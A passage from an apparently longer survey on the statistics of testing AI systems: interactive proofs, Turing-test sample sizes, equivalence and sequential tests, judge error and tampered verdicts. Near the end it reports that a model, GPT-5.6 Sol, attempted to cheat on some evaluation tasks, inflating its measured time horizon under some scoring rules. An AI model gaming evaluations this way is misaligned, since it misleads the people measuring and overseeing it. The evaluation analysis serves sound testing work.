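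The argument uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A *polynomial* amount grows with the size n of the problem like n² or n³, while an *exponential* amount grows like 2^n. When n is 50, n² is 2,500 and 2^n is about 10^15. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *NEXPTIME* contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It includes every problem in PSPACE and may include more.

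*IP* is the class of problems for which a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. *MIP* is the corresponding class for two provers who can't communicate during the questioning, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXPTIME. The second prover helps because the verifier can check the two against each other, as a detective does with suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may agree on a story beforehand, but they can't rehearse every detail the detective might ask about at random. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a polynomial-time verifier can check exponentially long computations in this way.

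Bradford and Wollowski split Turing's interrogator into a questioner and a judge, which gives their test four players.

| Player | Assumed power | Part in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Arbitrarily large | Prover |
| Human | Arbitrarily large | Verifier, and in effect a second prover |
| Computer | Polynomial time | Verifier |
| Judge | Polynomial time | Keeps the record and gives the verdict |

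When the judge faces the human, it can check the answers of two powerful parties, the questioner and the human, against each other, so together they can prove anything in MIP, which equals NEXPTIME. When it faces the computer, only the questioner is powerful, and the pair can prove only what is in IP, which equals PSPACE. If PSPACE and NEXPTIME differ, the judge can use a problem that is in MIP but not in IP to expose the computer with a probability as close to 1 as it likes.

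Nobody has proved that PSPACE and NEXPTIME differ, and Bradford and Wollowski state their conclusion conditionally. If their formal test can't tell humans from computers, then PSPACE equals NEXPTIME, or the problems that people can solve by conversing are exactly those in PSPACE, or both. They don't claim that a real Turing test would succeed.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Bradford and Wollowski assume that human intelligence includes everything machine intelligence can do and that no bounded machine can simulate it. But people can't solve large PSPACE problems in their heads, and an exam made of such problems would now probably show the human to be weaker. The paper is also not entirely consistent, because its main argument gives the human the power of an arbitrarily large but still bounded machine. Bradford and Wollowski say it is not clear that their formal test can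 tell human from machine if human intelligence exceeds even that.

Gonçalves cites Bradford and Wollowski for the asymmetry in his own test, where the evaluee is a strong prover and the examiner a weaker verifier. Their analysis reverses these roles, so that the questioner does the proving and the evaluee is a verifier whose weakness reveals what it is. The asymmetry Gonçalves wants does exist in the general theory of interactive proofs, but Bradford and Wollowski don't show how to use it on a strong AI system or work out how many questions a real test would need. Shieber noticed the reversed roles in 2007 and called the upshot of their analysis "unclear given the strong assumptions that they make".

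### Testers that expose every machine

In a different paper with the same title, *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, Chutchev (2010) asks which testers can expose which machines. His tester consists of an interrogator and a second participant, who replaces the human witness. The interrogator sends the same questions to the second participant and the machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine also loses if it fails to answer a question that the second participant has answered.

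If some program can reproduce the second participant's answers exactly, no examiner can expose every machine, because that program will pass. Chutchev also shows that if the examiner and the second participant are both ordinary programs, some machine can pass while ignoring the questions. It simulates the whole test internally and gives the answers that the second participant would give. This is possible because Chutchev's examiners make no secret random choices, so a machine can predict the test. There is no general method for building such a machine from a description of the examiner, but a developer with a copy of a predictable examiner could run it in advance and save the answers.

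A tester made of ordinary programs can still expose every machine that works within a fixed limit on its time or memory. Chutchev lists all the limited machines and applies Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. The second participant makes its first answer differ from the first machine's first answer, its second from the second machine's second, and so on, so it has disagreed with the nth machine by the nth question at the latest. The interrogator then works out which answer the second participant should have given. It doesn't need to ask anything, so in Chutchev's construction it sends a blank question every time.

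Nobody could run this test. There are about 2^1000 programs that are 1,000 bits long, which is shorter than most emails, so the second participant might not reach a particular one before the end of the universe. The second participant also has to exceed the limit on the machines it exposes, so this is again a case of a stronger party catching a weaker one.

To expose machines with no such limit, one part of the tester must do something that no program can, such as tell in every case whether a program will ever finish. Against machines that always give some answer, it is enough for the second participant to answer every question by tossing a fair coin. An interrogator that compares the answers with a list of all programs can then expose any such machine with probability at least 1 − 2/2^m, where the designer chooses m (99.8 per cent for m = 10). The coin-tosser stands out because it is unpredictable,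 which has little to do with intelligence.

### Block's memorising machine

Shieber restores the usual roles, with the evaluee as prover and the examiner as verifier. He claims only that interactive proofs are the right analogy for the Turing test, not that the test is one in the mathematical sense. He uses the analogy to answer an objection from the philosopher Ned Block.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that stores the reply a fictional Aunt Bertha would give to anything an interrogator could type at any point in an hour's conversation. It would pass any Turing test of up to an hour just by looking up replies. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, quotes Block's opinion that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956. Block concluded that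 whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, which a test of behaviour can't observe. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it isn't intelligent, regardless of the process behind that behaviour.

Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible and that it isn't intelligent. He therefore adds a condition to the test's idea of intelligence, that the system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The verifier then has to establish from behaviour alone that the evaluee can reply sensibly in general, including to questions it wasn't asked, and that it doesn't do so from an enormous memory.

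### From a sample to an ability

Shieber compares the test to throwing darts at a black board with a red region of unknown size. The board stands for all possible questions, and the red region for those the evaluee can answer. If the darts land at random and 75 of 100 hit red, the red region very probably covers more than half the board.

Suppose an evaluee counts as having an ability if it can answer at least half of all possible questions. The verifier draws k questions at random and passes an evaluee that gets more than 75 per cent of them right. A *false pass* occurs when an evaluee passes but can answer fewer than half of all possible questions.

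To bound the chance of a false pass, take an evaluee just at the limit. It should get about k/2 answers wrong, so to pass it must make fewer than half as many mistakes as expected. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, states that the number of mistakes falls below (1 − δ) times its expected value μ with a probability of less than e^(−μδ²/2). Putting in μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2 gives

chance of a false pass < e^(−k/16)

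The bound is cautious, as a comparison with the exact chance for an evaluee that is right half the time shows.

| Questions (k) | Bound | Exact chance of at least 75% right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 300 | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 10^18 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^27 | 1 in 10^58 |

For k = 300, both of Shieber's papers give the bound as 1 in 10^10, which is about 70 times smaller than the formula's value. He adds that at this rate he would expect no false passes even if all of humanity took the test, but the correct bound would allow several dozen. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the exact chance of a false pass is far smaller than either figure.

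The chance of wrongly failing a good evaluee shrinks in the same way, provided its real ability is well above 75 per cent. If the ability threshold is tl and the pass mark is ts, the general bound is e^(−ck), with c = (ts − tl)² ÷ (2(1 − tl)). A narrower gap between the two requires more questions. With a threshold of 80 per cent and a pass mark of 85, the verifier needs about 1,100 questions to reduce the bound to 1 in 1,000, compared with about 110 in Shieber's example.

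All of this concerns the proportion of questions an evaluee fails. An evaluee that fails one question in a billion, for instance because of a planted fault, will pass the test almost every time.

### How much a machine would have to remember

A benchmark is easy to memorise because the storage it needs grows only in proportion to its length. For example, 10,000 question-and-answer pairs of 500 characters each fit into about 5 megabytes. In open conversation, the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. If an interrogator had just 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a ten-turn conversation could go in 10^30 ways. A machine that relied on lookup would need stored replies for at least half of these conversations to have the ability that Shieber's sample tests for.

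Shieber calculates how long such a machine could last if its memory filled the universe. He assumes that nothing smaller than about 10^−35 metres across can store a bit, which allows 10^105 bits in a cubic metre. The part of the universe that can affect any one place is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres, so it can hold no more than 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200.

English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2^n plausible texts of n characters. This number passes 10^200 when n is about 670, or 140 words, less than a minute of speech. The result hardly depends on the estimate of the universe's capacity. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the machine would still run out of storage after about 4,000 characters, or 800 words. A tighter limit from black hole physics, about 10^120 bits, reduces the length to about 400 characters. Shieber's later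 paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for communication time. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the longest test such a machine could pass at a few seconds.

This answers Block convincingly, but current AI systems easily meet the standard it sets. By the same formula, a one-terabyte language model could store replies for conversations of only about 43 characters. Any model that can chat sensibly for a minute must therefore be doing more than lookup, although it may still have memorised a leaked benchmark. Shieber doesn't claim to have shown that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence, since an argument other than Block's might still succeed.

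### What the verifier has to draw and check

The bound assumes that the verifier draws its questions independently and uniformly from the whole space. This is easy for sums of two six-digit numbers but hard even to define for conversation. If the verifier typed random strings of characters, nearly all of them would be gibberish, and a program that always replied "Sorry, what do you mean?" would make sense almost every time. The verifier therefore has to favour some questions over others, and its conclusion applies only to the evaluee's ability on that mix. A thousand questions drawn from conversations like those in Jones and Bergen's experiments would justify great confidence about the evaluee's ability to make small talk, but no confidence about its ability to answer physics questions.

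Shieber acknowledges that human judges don't sample independently, because they choose the next question after seeing the last answer. He suggests that this could make errors much rarer, and it probably would if the judge were good at finding weak spots. But without independence, his formula no longer gives the error rate, and a judge who drifted towards topics that the evaluee handles well could do worse than one who chose questions at random.

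The verifier must also be able to tell whether an answer is right. Suppose the evaluee is right half the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The evaluee will then score 75 per cent on average. Asking ten times as many questions would make the tester more confident in this inflated score without correcting it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build such mistakes into the theory. Their verifier is a person who has to decide whether to accept a claim by a language model. Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the least chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

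1 − c(1 − q)

The verifier starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this number after each passed check. If any check fails, it rejects the claim. If the verifier accepts only when the score reaches 1,000, the chance that it ever accepts a false claim is at most 1 in 1,000, provided q and c hold throughout. This limit applies whatever strategy the model uses, even if the verifier bases its questions on the model's earlier replies.

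In the graph protocol, q is ½. The table applies their formulas to a person acting as the verifier and assumes that an honest prover always replies correctly.

| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 98% | 11 | 80% |
| 80% | 14 | 4% |

A somewhat unreliable checker needs only a few more rounds to keep false claims out. True claims are in greater danger, because each extra round is another chance to reject one by mistake. The last column gives only a guaranteed minimum, since a faulty check may still give the right result by luck.

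Random checks are also inefficient when a claim can be false in just one place. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use the example of a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check will find it 1 per cent of the time. An organiser who never makes a mistake would need 299 random checks to pass to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5 per cent. Checking every requirement once would take 100 checks and leave no doubt. The graph protocol works so well because a false claim has an even chance of failing at every question.

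Supplying q and c for each task is the hard part when the questions are in ordinary language. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Replacing the human judges with a language model doesn't supply q and c, because a judge's average accuracy doesn't guarantee its accuracy against an evaluee that tries to fool it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also ran simulations in which one language model checked another's answers to two sets of difficult questions. The answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

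### Transcripts and go-betweens

A successful interactive proof convinces only the party that asked the questions. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell whether the verifier chose the questions at random or gave them to the prover beforehand. Shieber points out that the Turing test has the same limitation. In what he calls a "cooked demo", the examiner keeps to topics that the system's programmers have prepared for, and the conversation looks as impressive to an outsider as a fair test would. A company that publishes a transcript of its own examiner questioning its own system therefore proves little to outsiders, who need to run the examiner themselves or trust whoever did.

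A prover can also pass by relaying someone else's answers. Block gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He appears to play brilliantly but needn't know any strategy. Shieber wrote a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests, passing each judge's messages to the other. A prover with an internet connection could forward the questions to a stronger system, so the tester has to control what the prover can access during the test.

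### Models that prove their answers

A tester can avoid most of the difficulty of checking answers by requiring the model being tested to prove each one. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to convince a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. Suppose a model gives 21 as the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462, and adds that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, which is 21, so it can't be larger than 21. This check works even if the verifier has no method for finding the answer and the model is unreliable.

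Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out that under this guarantee the verifier has to resist false answers from every possible prover, while the model's success at proving true ones is only an average over some range of questions. A self-proving model may therefore be unable to prove a correct answer, but it has very little chance of getting a wrong one accepted.

A proof shows that an answer is correct, but not that the model has a general ability. A model that had memorised 1,000 published problems with their proofs would satisfy the verifier on all of them. To test ability, the verifier would have to draw new problems at random and require a proof for each. The test would then meet both of Shieber's conditions, and his bound would apply, with a small allowance for wrong proofs that pass. Such a test would come close to what Gonçalves describes, with a weak examiner, a strong evaluee and an error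 rate that the tester can calculate. But it works only where somebody can write one program that draws problems from the whole subject and another that checks the proofs.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day try to relax the second requirement. They point out that self-proving models and similar systems depend on verifiers designed by hand, and they train the verifier as well as the prover. This might extend the method to subjects where nobody can write down the rules for checking an answer. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that training a model against a weaker verifier also made its solutions easier for people to check in limited time. However, a learned verifier loses the main advantage of a hand-written one unless someone can prove that it rejects false answers from every prover. Without such a proof, a prover that was not used in training may find wrong answers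 that the verifier accepts.

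## How many trials, against what standard, and when to stop

Shieber's bound on false passes holds for an examiner that draws its questions independently, marks them correctly, and fixes the number of questions and the pass mark beforehand. Few real tests meet all these conditions. One person may judge several games, judges make mistakes, someone may tamper with the verdicts, and a tester who can see the running score may stop when it is favorable. Each of these problems changes the number of trials a test needs, and with enough tampering no number is sufficient.

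### Failing to find a difference

Jones and Bergen counted Llama with the persona prompt as passing because its 49 wins in 108 games with undergraduates were not significantly below half. If the interrogators had been guessing, a result at least that low would have occurred about 17 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when this figure, the *p-value*, is below 5 per cent.

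A rule of this kind makes small studies easy to pass. With four games, a machine would pass even if all four interrogators identified it, because four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games with Prolific workers, or 42 per cent, and Jones and Bergen describe it as indistinguishable from humans in that group. If it had won at the same rate over 147 games, the number GPT-4.5 played there with the persona, the rate would have been significantly below 50 per cent and it would have failed.

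The ELIZA games show that the interrogators were trying, but ELIZA's overall win rate was 27 points below 50 per cent. A study can detect a gap that large and still miss a smaller one. If Llama's true win rate with undergraduates had been 40 per cent, a study of 108 games would have had only about a two in three chance of finding it significantly below 50 per cent.

A *confidence interval* describes the evidence better than a verdict of "not significant" because it gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. Llama's 95 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the undergraduates may have been guessing or may have been right nearly two times in three.

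Segersven and Henttonen used a similar rule in Finland, where the verdicts of 36 judges did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.865). The p-value is not the probability that the judges were guessing. If each undecided verdict counts as half right, the 95 per cent interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35 to 68 per cent.

The published version of Jones and Bergen's paper also misreports the result of Llama's games with undergraduates. It gives two sets of figures, a z-score of −0.961 with a p-value of 0.08 and a z-score of −0.193 with a p-value of 0.83. (A z-score is the number of standard errors between a result and its expected value.) The 49 wins and 59 losses give a z-score of −0.96 and a p-value of 0.17 for a win rate below chance. The printed 0.08 is half of that, 0.83 is the p-value for a win rate above chance, and 0.193 matches the standard error used to calculate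 the z-score. These errors don't change the conclusion, since 0.17 is even further from significance than 0.08.

### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The designers first choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they agree to treat as no difference. The machine passes only if the data rule out anything larger. With a margin of 10 percentage points around 50, the tester asks two questions:

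1. Do the data rule out a true win rate of 40 per cent or less?
2. Do they rule out a true win rate of 60 per cent or more?

Both answers must be yes, each with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. A quick way to check is to calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval, which leaves out 5 per cent at each end, and see whether it lies entirely between 40 and 60.

Llama's games with undergraduates easily rule out a true win rate of 60 per cent. They don't rule out 40 per cent, because a machine with that true rate would win 49 or more of 108 games about 15 per cent of the time. The study therefore shows neither a difference from 50 per cent nor equivalence within 10 points of it.

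The table shows the test's outcome for several of the results. The criterion in the third column is only that the machine be at most 10 points less convincing than a person, so only the lower limit matters.

| Evaluee and interrogators | 90% interval | No worse than people, within 10 points | Equivalent, within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with persona, undergraduates | 37–53% | Not shown | Not shown |
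| Llama with persona, Prolific | 58–71% | Shown | Not shown |
| Llama with persona, Prolific, 15 minutes | 49–62% | Shown | Not shown |
| GPT-5 with persona, Prolific, 15 minutes | 53–66% | Shown | Not shown |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, undergraduates | 62–76% | Shown | Ruled out |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific | 33–51% | Not shown | Not shown |

No evaluee in the three studies meets the two-sided standard. GPT-4.5 with the persona fails it because interrogators chose it as the human too often. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that doing significantly better than people might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can be more convincing than most people, just as it can be a better poet. The one-sided standard is more sensible for a test of deception, since a fraudster gains from being more convincing than a real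 person. The two-sided standard suits a researcher who wants a realistic stand-in for human participants.

If the true win rate is p and the margin is m, the number of independent games needed is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

when p is exactly 50 per cent. The first number limits the chance of a false pass to 5 per cent, and the second gives a truly equivalent machine an 80 per cent chance of passing, which statisticians call 80 per cent *power*. A 10-point margin needs about 214 games and a 5-point margin about 857. Halving the margin always quadruples the number of games.

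These figures are optimistic because they assume a true rate of exactly 50 per cent, which few machines will have. If the rate is 45 per cent, the machine is only 5 points above the lower limit of a 10-point margin, and the test needs about 610 games for the same power. The number also rises if researchers must measure the human error rate used as the standard, as in Turing's game between a man and a woman. If the human and machine rates are both near 50 per cent, a 10-point margin needs about 430 games with the machine and another 430 without it.

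The margin has to be chosen to suit the application, since statistics can't determine it. If 25 independent interrogators are each right 60 per cent of the time, only ten points above chance, their majority vote will be right about 85 per cent of the time. A site that can put several moderators on each suspicious account should choose a narrower margin than one that relies on a single moderator.

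### Several verdicts from one person

The formula counts independent games. If one person judges the same evaluee ten times, the verdicts will tend to agree, because that person brings the same ideas about machines to every game. The usual correction divides the number of verdicts by the *design effect*,

1 + (k − 1) × r

where k is the number of verdicts per person and r is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person. If 100 people give four verdicts each and r is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6 and the 400 verdicts are worth 250 independent ones.

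Jones and Bergen largely avoided this problem in their five-minute studies. Each participant acted as interrogator four times but met each persona-prompted model only once, so Llama's 108 verdicts came from 108 different interrogators. Some dependence may remain because participants also served as human witnesses, and a very convincing witness could appear in several games.

In Finland, 36 participants gave 178 provisional verdicts, about five each. Segersven and Henttonen calculated one score for each person and analysed those scores, a simple and sound way to handle repeated judgements. The scores varied enough between people to suggest that the 178 verdicts carried only about as much information as 100 independent ones.

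A machine examiner can create much larger clusters, because it can write many questions from one source. Suppose it writes 1,000 questions from 50 passages, 20 from each, and the correlation between answers about the same passage is 0.3. The design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Asking a machine judge to mark the same answer again may add nothing, since a judge with no randomness will repeat its verdict.

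### Fixing the plan and counting the attempts

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the rule after seeing the result. Segersven and Henttonen predicted that the model would fail, but their registered rule led them to report a pass. But a study can follow its registered rule and still reach a weak conclusion, as theirs did by treating the lack of a significant difference as a pass. The plan for an equivalence test should state the margin, the number of independent judges and how the researchers will treat missing or undecided verdicts.

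It should also state how many versions of the evaluee they will try. If a developer tests 35 combinations of prompts and models, each has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 83 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of attempts, so each combination may have at most a 0.14 per cent chance of a false pass. The developer can instead choose the best combination in a pilot and test it on new games, as Jones and Bergen did.

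The Bonferroni correction makes passing easier when a machine passes by not differing significantly from people, because a stricter threshold makes a difference harder to establish. With 35 attempts and the corrected threshold, a machine that won only 36 per cent of 108 games would pass. In an equivalence test, the correction makes passing harder, as intended, because passing requires a significant result.

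### Stopping once the answer is clear

Researchers often want to look at the results before the planned end, but repeated looks raise the false-positive rate of an ordinary significance test. Someone who checks ten times as the data arrive and stops at the first p-value below 5 per cent has about a 19 per cent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that permits a look after every observation. Suppose a tester wants to know whether interrogators are guessing or are right 70 per cent of the time, the figure in Turing's forecast. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each game:

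- After a right verdict, multiply the score by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4.
- After a wrong verdict, multiply it by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.
- Stop and conclude 70 per cent if the score reaches 19, or guessing if it falls to 1/19.

The score is the ratio of the verdicts' probabilities at the two accuracies. The limits of 19 and 1/19 come from allowing a 5 per cent error rate in each direction (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). The test ends after nine right verdicts in a row or six wrong ones in a row.

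Wald's method takes about 31 games on average if either of the two accuracies is the true one, whereas a fixed design with the same error rates takes about 63. The actual average is slightly above 31 because the score usually overshoots the limit. The saving comes from clear cases, and the length of any one test is unpredictable. If interrogators are right 60 per cent of the time, halfway between the two accuracies, the test takes about 50 games on average and lasts more than 100 in roughly one case in ten.

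Wald's method chooses between two stated accuracies, here 50 and 70 per cent, so it can't show that interrogators are exactly guessing. If they are right 55 per cent of the time, the test will classify them as guessing about four times in five, because 55 is closer to 50 than to 70. A tester who wants to establish equivalence has to build the equivalence margin into the hypotheses.

### Tests for an examiner that adapts

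Wald's calculation assumes that the chance of a right verdict is the same in every game. A machine adversary breaks this assumption by choosing each question based on earlier answers. *Anytime-valid* tests deal with this by treating the evaluation as a series of bets against a claim.

Suppose a developer claims that its system has at least a 90 per cent chance of answering any permitted question, whatever has come before. The adversary starts with one imaginary pound. Before each answer, it stakes 10 per cent of its money on a failure, at odds that would be fair if failures happened 10 per cent of the time. A failure then multiplies its money by 1.9, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.9. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the expected multiplier is

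0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

If the claim is true, the adversary can't expect to make money, however cleverly it chooses its questions. A theorem by Jean Ville then limits the chance that its money ever reaches £20 to 1 in 20. The adversary can therefore stop whenever it likes and reject the claim if it has reached £20. It may use everything it has seen to choose the next question and stake, as long as it fixes both before seeing the answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's score for checking a language model's claims works on the same principle.

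Against a system that fails 30 per cent of the adversary's questions, this takes about 25 questions. If the adversary finds a type of question that the system always fails, five questions are enough.

The test rejects a claim about every permitted question, so it doesn't estimate the system's average ability. An adversary that finds one weak topic may win quickly against a system that answers 99 per cent of ordinary questions. If the adversary fails to reach £20, that is poor evidence for the claim, since it may have missed a weak topic.

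Marking errors can break the guarantee too. If a judge fails 5 per cent of right answers, a system with 90 per cent ability will appear to fail up to 14.5 per cent of questions. The adversary's money would then grow by 4.5 per cent per question on average even though the claim is true. To prevent this, the tester has to set the odds for a failure rate of 14.5 per cent.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

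In an ability test, the pass rate depends on the judge, and a tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct it. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. If a judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, the formula corrects a reported rate of 75 per cent to 50 per cent. If the judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, it corrects a reported 78 per cent to 80 per cent.

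The correction removes the bias, but dividing by s − f also magnifies the random error. With the first judge, the confidence interval becomes twice as wide, and the tester needs four times as many questions to bring it back to its original width. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, s − f is zero and no correction can recover anything from its verdicts.

The tester also has to measure s and f, using control answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose the second judge's rates come from 100 right and 100 wrong control answers, and the evaluee answers 400 questions. The corrected 80 per cent then has a margin of error of about 6 points. Even an unlimited number of test questions would reduce this only to about 4 points, because the tester would still be unsure how often the judge rejects right answers. Beyond a certain point, adding control answers improves the estimate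 more than adding test questions.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the evaluee's answers as on the control answers. The rates may differ if the judge favours a related model or if the evaluee adds persuasive remarks. The control answers should therefore include some in the evaluee's style, marked by people or by a program that can compute the correct answer.

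### How far corrupted verdicts can move a result

Random mistakes occur at a stable rate that the tester can estimate, but someone who tampers with verdicts can choose the most damaging changes. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) analyses three versions of such an adversary, who in each case sees the honest data before changing any of it. The adversary may gain control of each observation with a fixed probability, gain control of a fixed number selected at random, or choose which observations to replace.

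Suppose an adversary controls a share e of the verdicts, picked at random. If the true win rate is t, it can make the reported rate anything from

(1 − e) × t   to   (1 − e) × t + e

With e = 5 per cent, a true rate of 45 per cent can be measured as anything from 42.8 to 47.8 per cent. If the adversary can choose which verdicts to change, it will turn only losses into wins, which can raise the measured rate to 50 per cent. In Llama's games with undergraduates, five changed verdicts would have turned 49 wins into 54, exactly half of the 108 games.

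A tester can allow for this by tightening the margin. To show that the true win rate is within 10 points of 50 when an adversary may have changed any 5 per cent of the verdicts, the reported rate has to be within 5 points of 50. That raises the number of games needed from about 214 to about 857, even if nobody cheats. An adversary who can change 10 per cent of the verdicts can make a true rate of 40 per cent appear to be 50, and playing more games will not reveal the change.

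The same happens when a tester uses a fixed design to distinguish 50 per cent accuracy from 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction.

| Share of verdicts an adversary can choose and change | Games needed |
|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| 2% | about 100 |
| 5% | about 250 |
| 8% | about 1,550 |
| 9% | about 6,200 |
| 10% | No number is enough |

At a share of 10 per cent, the adversary can make either accuracy appear to be 60 per cent. Just below 10 per cent, a small change in the assumed share greatly changes the number of games needed.

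Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the problem for any two hypotheses and show that a sufficiently small share of corruption changes the required sample by at most a constant factor. But for some pairs of hypotheses, a tiny relative increase in that share makes the required sample jump. They also show that a test designed for slightly less corruption than is present can fail completely, with its two error rates adding up to nearly 100 per cent as the sample grows.

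Their examples have three possible outcomes, so the danger is greater for judges that report more than right or wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of machine transcripts contain a phrase that no human would write, and machines use slang in 55 per cent of transcripts and humans in 50 per cent. With clean data, if one source produces about 300 transcripts and is a machine, the phrase is very likely to appear. But if an adversary can alter 1 per cent of transcripts, it can plant the phrase in human ones equally often. The tester then has to rely on the slang and needs about 3,000 transcripts.

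In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber found the standard defence, a test that limits the weight any single observation can carry. Without that limit, one transcript on which a machine judge is 99.9 per cent sure could outweigh dozens of cautious verdicts, which would make it the best one to corrupt. As Vallinayagam and colleagues explain, no test does better than Huber's in the worst case if the tester sets the limits correctly, which requires knowing how much corruption to expect.

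Vallinayagam and colleagues also find that the kind of adversary the tester assumes makes little difference. An adversary that sees all the data before acting is about as powerful as one that acts blindly but controls a slightly larger share of the data. One that can alter any observations is no more powerful, up to a constant factor in the sample size, than one that can only add bad data but has twice the share. The win rates above show the same pattern. Controlling a random 10 per cent of verdicts could raise a 45 per cent win rate to 50.5, about as far as changing a chosen 5 per cent would. A tester should therefore worry more about the size of e than about the kind of adversary.

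Estimating e requires evidence from outside the verdicts, such as an audit of accounts or laboratory repeats of some games. It is safer to overestimate e, which leads to more trials than necessary, than to underestimate it, which can make the test worthless.

Managoli and colleagues let the test abstain when the data fit neither hypothesis well. They count abstaining as an error if the data are clean, but not if someone has corrupted them. Suppose the tester plays 200 games to separate 50 from 70 per cent accuracy and must choose the nearer one. An adversary that changes 5 per cent of the verdicts can cause a wrong conclusion up to about 8 per cent of the time. If the tester abstains whenever the reported accuracy is between 56 and 64 per cent, that chance falls below 1 per cent, but the tester will also abstain in up to about 5 per cent of tests with clean data. This works only if the true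 accuracy must be either 50 or 70 per cent, because a true accuracy of 60 would look like tampering.

### One set of answers and three scores

Evaluators must decide what counts as a success before they do any of these calculations. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the human working time required for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on some of the tasks, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

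| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest and is far outside the lowest figure's confidence interval. That interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR chooses a rule. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

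Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes a task by permitted means, while counting it as success measures how often the model satisfies the scorer, which may matter to someone worried about what the model could get away with. Excluding the cheating attempts affects some tasks more than others. METR found that it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

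A tester who could choose among these rules after the test could report almost any conclusion about the model. METR's standard rule was already in place, so readers can roughly compare the 11.3 hours with other models' results under the same rule. But the rule doesn't show how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating.

Undecided verdicts cause a milder form of the same problem. Segersven and Henttonen treated every verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided, which applied to 42 of the 178 provisional verdicts. Judges were right in 66 of the other 136. Their accuracy is 37 per cent if undecided verdicts count as wrong, and 49 per cent if they count as half right or are excluded. At 37 per cent, the model would seem more convincing than people, while at 49 per cent, judges would seem to be guessing. The researchers had registered their treatment of undecided verdicts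 in advance, so they couldn't choose between these interpretations later.

### Rules written for a bet, a forecast and a panel

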